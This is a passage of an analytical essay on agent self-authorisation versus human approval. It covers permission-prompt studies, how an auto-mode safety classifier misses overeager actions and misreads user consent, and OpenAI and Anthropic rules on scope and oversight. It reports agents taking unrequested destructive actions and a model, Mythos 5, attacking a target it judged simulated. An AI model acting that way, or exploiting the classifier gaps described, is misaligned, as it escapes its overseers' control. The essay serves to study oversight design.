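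The case for acting on the agent's own estimate is most persuasive when no rule covers the emergency and no reversible step is available. Even someone who thinks the owners have the right to decide could then argue that they would have agreed. However, the agent has to estimate their agreement too. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told the model to default to inaction if two of its highest-ranking principles conflicted.

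### How reliable are human approvals?

An agent that asks too often may get answers of little value. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the reported figure was 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Measuring how well people spot danger requires showing them commands known to be dangerous.

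In an Anthropic coding study, 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if approved. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier, an AI model that approves or blocks actions, blocked 937 (89%). The testers also became less careful over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

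Having a person also review each command would have added little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about sixteen if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed also seem to have been harder for people to spot.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the experiment, so the study doesn't show how people behave when their own work is at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. It reports a similar difference in real use, where 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But a safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, an AI model graded the harm, and users who chose auto mode may have been doing different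 work.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people stop paying attention when they have to confirm every few steps. But he points out that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

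None of this shows that an agent can rely on its own estimate, because the classifier is a separate system and the experiment didn't test how well an agent would have judged its own commands. Poor human review does make asking less worthwhile. In the cache example, if the engineer would stop only 13.6% of harmful actions instead of all of them, the risk above which asking is worthwhile rises from 0.21% to 1.5%. An agent may therefore lose little by asking less often, but poor review doesn't make its risk estimates any more accurate.

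A better response is to ask fewer, more important questions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may reject many of those plans because they want something different rather than because they notice a danger, but they are at least reading them. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks a model to book a business trip. Before booking anything, the model lists the flights, hotel and transport it would arrange and proposes a total budget of $4,000. The user can approve everything at once, and the model must ask again before changing the budget.

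### What the approver should be told

Even an attentive approver can underestimate a risk because of the optimizer's curse if they see only the action the agent chose. The engineer's colleague, for example, saw only the plan to clear the cache, with an estimated risk of 0.6%. If the agent chose that plan from ten shortcuts, the request should also list the other nine with their estimated risks, identify the runner-up, and include the uncertainty in the estimates.

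The rejected options help the colleague estimate how risky such actions usually are. If the ten estimates centre on 5% with a standard deviation of 0.71 powers of ten, and the agent's errors have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, about half the variance is noise. Shrinking the estimate for the cache towards 5% then raises it from 0.6% to a median of about 1.7%, with an expected risk of about 2.4%. A colleague with a limit of 1% should refuse this request, although the 0.6% estimate looked safe on its own. An approver with good records of similar shortcuts wouldn't need the list for this purpose, but few approvers will have them.

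The runner-up gives the colleague an alternative. If the runner-up is moving the old backup, with an estimated risk of 0.9%, the two estimates differ by much less than the noise, so the agent has little basis for preferring the cache. The colleague might choose to move the backup because that is easier to reverse. If the runner-up is the team's established procedure, with a known risk of 1%, the colleague can compare the agent's guess about the cache with the procedure's long record.

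The agent should give a plausible range for the risk and explain what the estimate is based on. Its request should also disclose whether it estimated the same risk repeatedly and whether anyone else has already refused. The software can make this information more reliable by recording each estimate as the agent makes it, so that the agent can't leave out the inconvenient ones.

If the agent wrongly believes that last night's backup succeeded, all ten estimates on the list may be too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Longer requests also take more effort to read, so if an agent attached a full list to every minor command, people would soon approve those requests without reading them too.

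### Approval without the agent's reasoning

Anthropic's classifier gets less information than this about the agent's thinking. According to Anthropic, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than permission to act. The agent therefore can't obtain approval by claiming the risk is low.

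Anthropic also tested other versions of the classifier, which was worse at catching overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the command results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested. This suggests that an approver should get facts about the alternatives but be wary of the agent's arguments for its choice, although Anthropic tested only a classifier, not human reviewers.

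The classifier uses a quick filter to flag suspicious actions, then a slower review determines whether to block them. The review reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of 52 real overeager actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the change's history on the server. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that solved the problem without making the classifier worse overall. A more accurate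 risk estimate wouldn't have prevented these mistakes, which supports the view that danger and permission are separate questions.

Authorisation can also become unclear when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so the task looks like a user's request. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

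After a block, the agent normally looks for a safer approach. Claude Code asks a person to take over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. As with any checker that allows retries, each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss a dangerous action. Anthropic tells the agent not to try to bypass a block, but that instruction again relies on the agent's judgement of what counts as a safer approach.

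### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required the user and the model to agree on a scope setting out the goals the model could pursue, the side effects it could cause and when it had to ask. OpenAI's stated reason was to prevent damaging misunderstandings and surprises. The model needed explicit authorisation for activities such as hacking, acquiring resources and starting other agents, however safe it thought they were.

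Another rule told the model to assume that its actions had real effects, even if it was probably in a simulation, unless someone had explicitly told it otherwise. An agent that followed this rule couldn't justify an attack by deciding that the target wasn't real, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests.

OpenAI has since revised the document more than once, and it published a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changes include clearer guidance on authorisation and explicit guidance on supporting human correction. They also move the control of side effects from the highest level, where users couldn't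 override it, to the user level, where they can explicitly do so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this change but considers the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. Under the new version, a model's confidence that its side effects are harmless still doesn't waive the rule.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, generally favours good judgement over strict rules, except where errors would be very harmful, individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or the lack of a firm rule would encourage manipulation. The first two conditions are also part of the argument for banning self-authorised action. Manipulation is another reason for a ban, because if a low risk estimate were enough for permission, anyone who could trick the agent into making one could in effect grant permission.

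The constitution is stricter about human oversight. It says Claude should not undermine appropriate oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because imperfect training may have left it with harmful values or mistaken views. The argument from the optimizer's curse is similar, since there too the agent's confidence may be a product of the error. But ordinary noise is enough to cause the curse, even if nothing went wrong in training. The rule on oversight is also narrower than a duty to ask first. It protects people who act as a check on the model, for example by telling it to stop, and an agent that clears a cache without asking hasn't necessarily resisted anyone.

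OpenAI's concern about misunderstandings would matter less if models understood exactly what users wanted, and Anthropic's concern would matter less if people could verify a model's values and judgement. Anthropic says that prioritising oversight suits the current period of AI development.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI made a similar admission about its update. The 2025 Model Spec therefore also proposed recording each agreed scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, maximum cost and deadline. The software that runs the agent can then enforce those limits, even if the agent is convinced that exceeding them would be safe.
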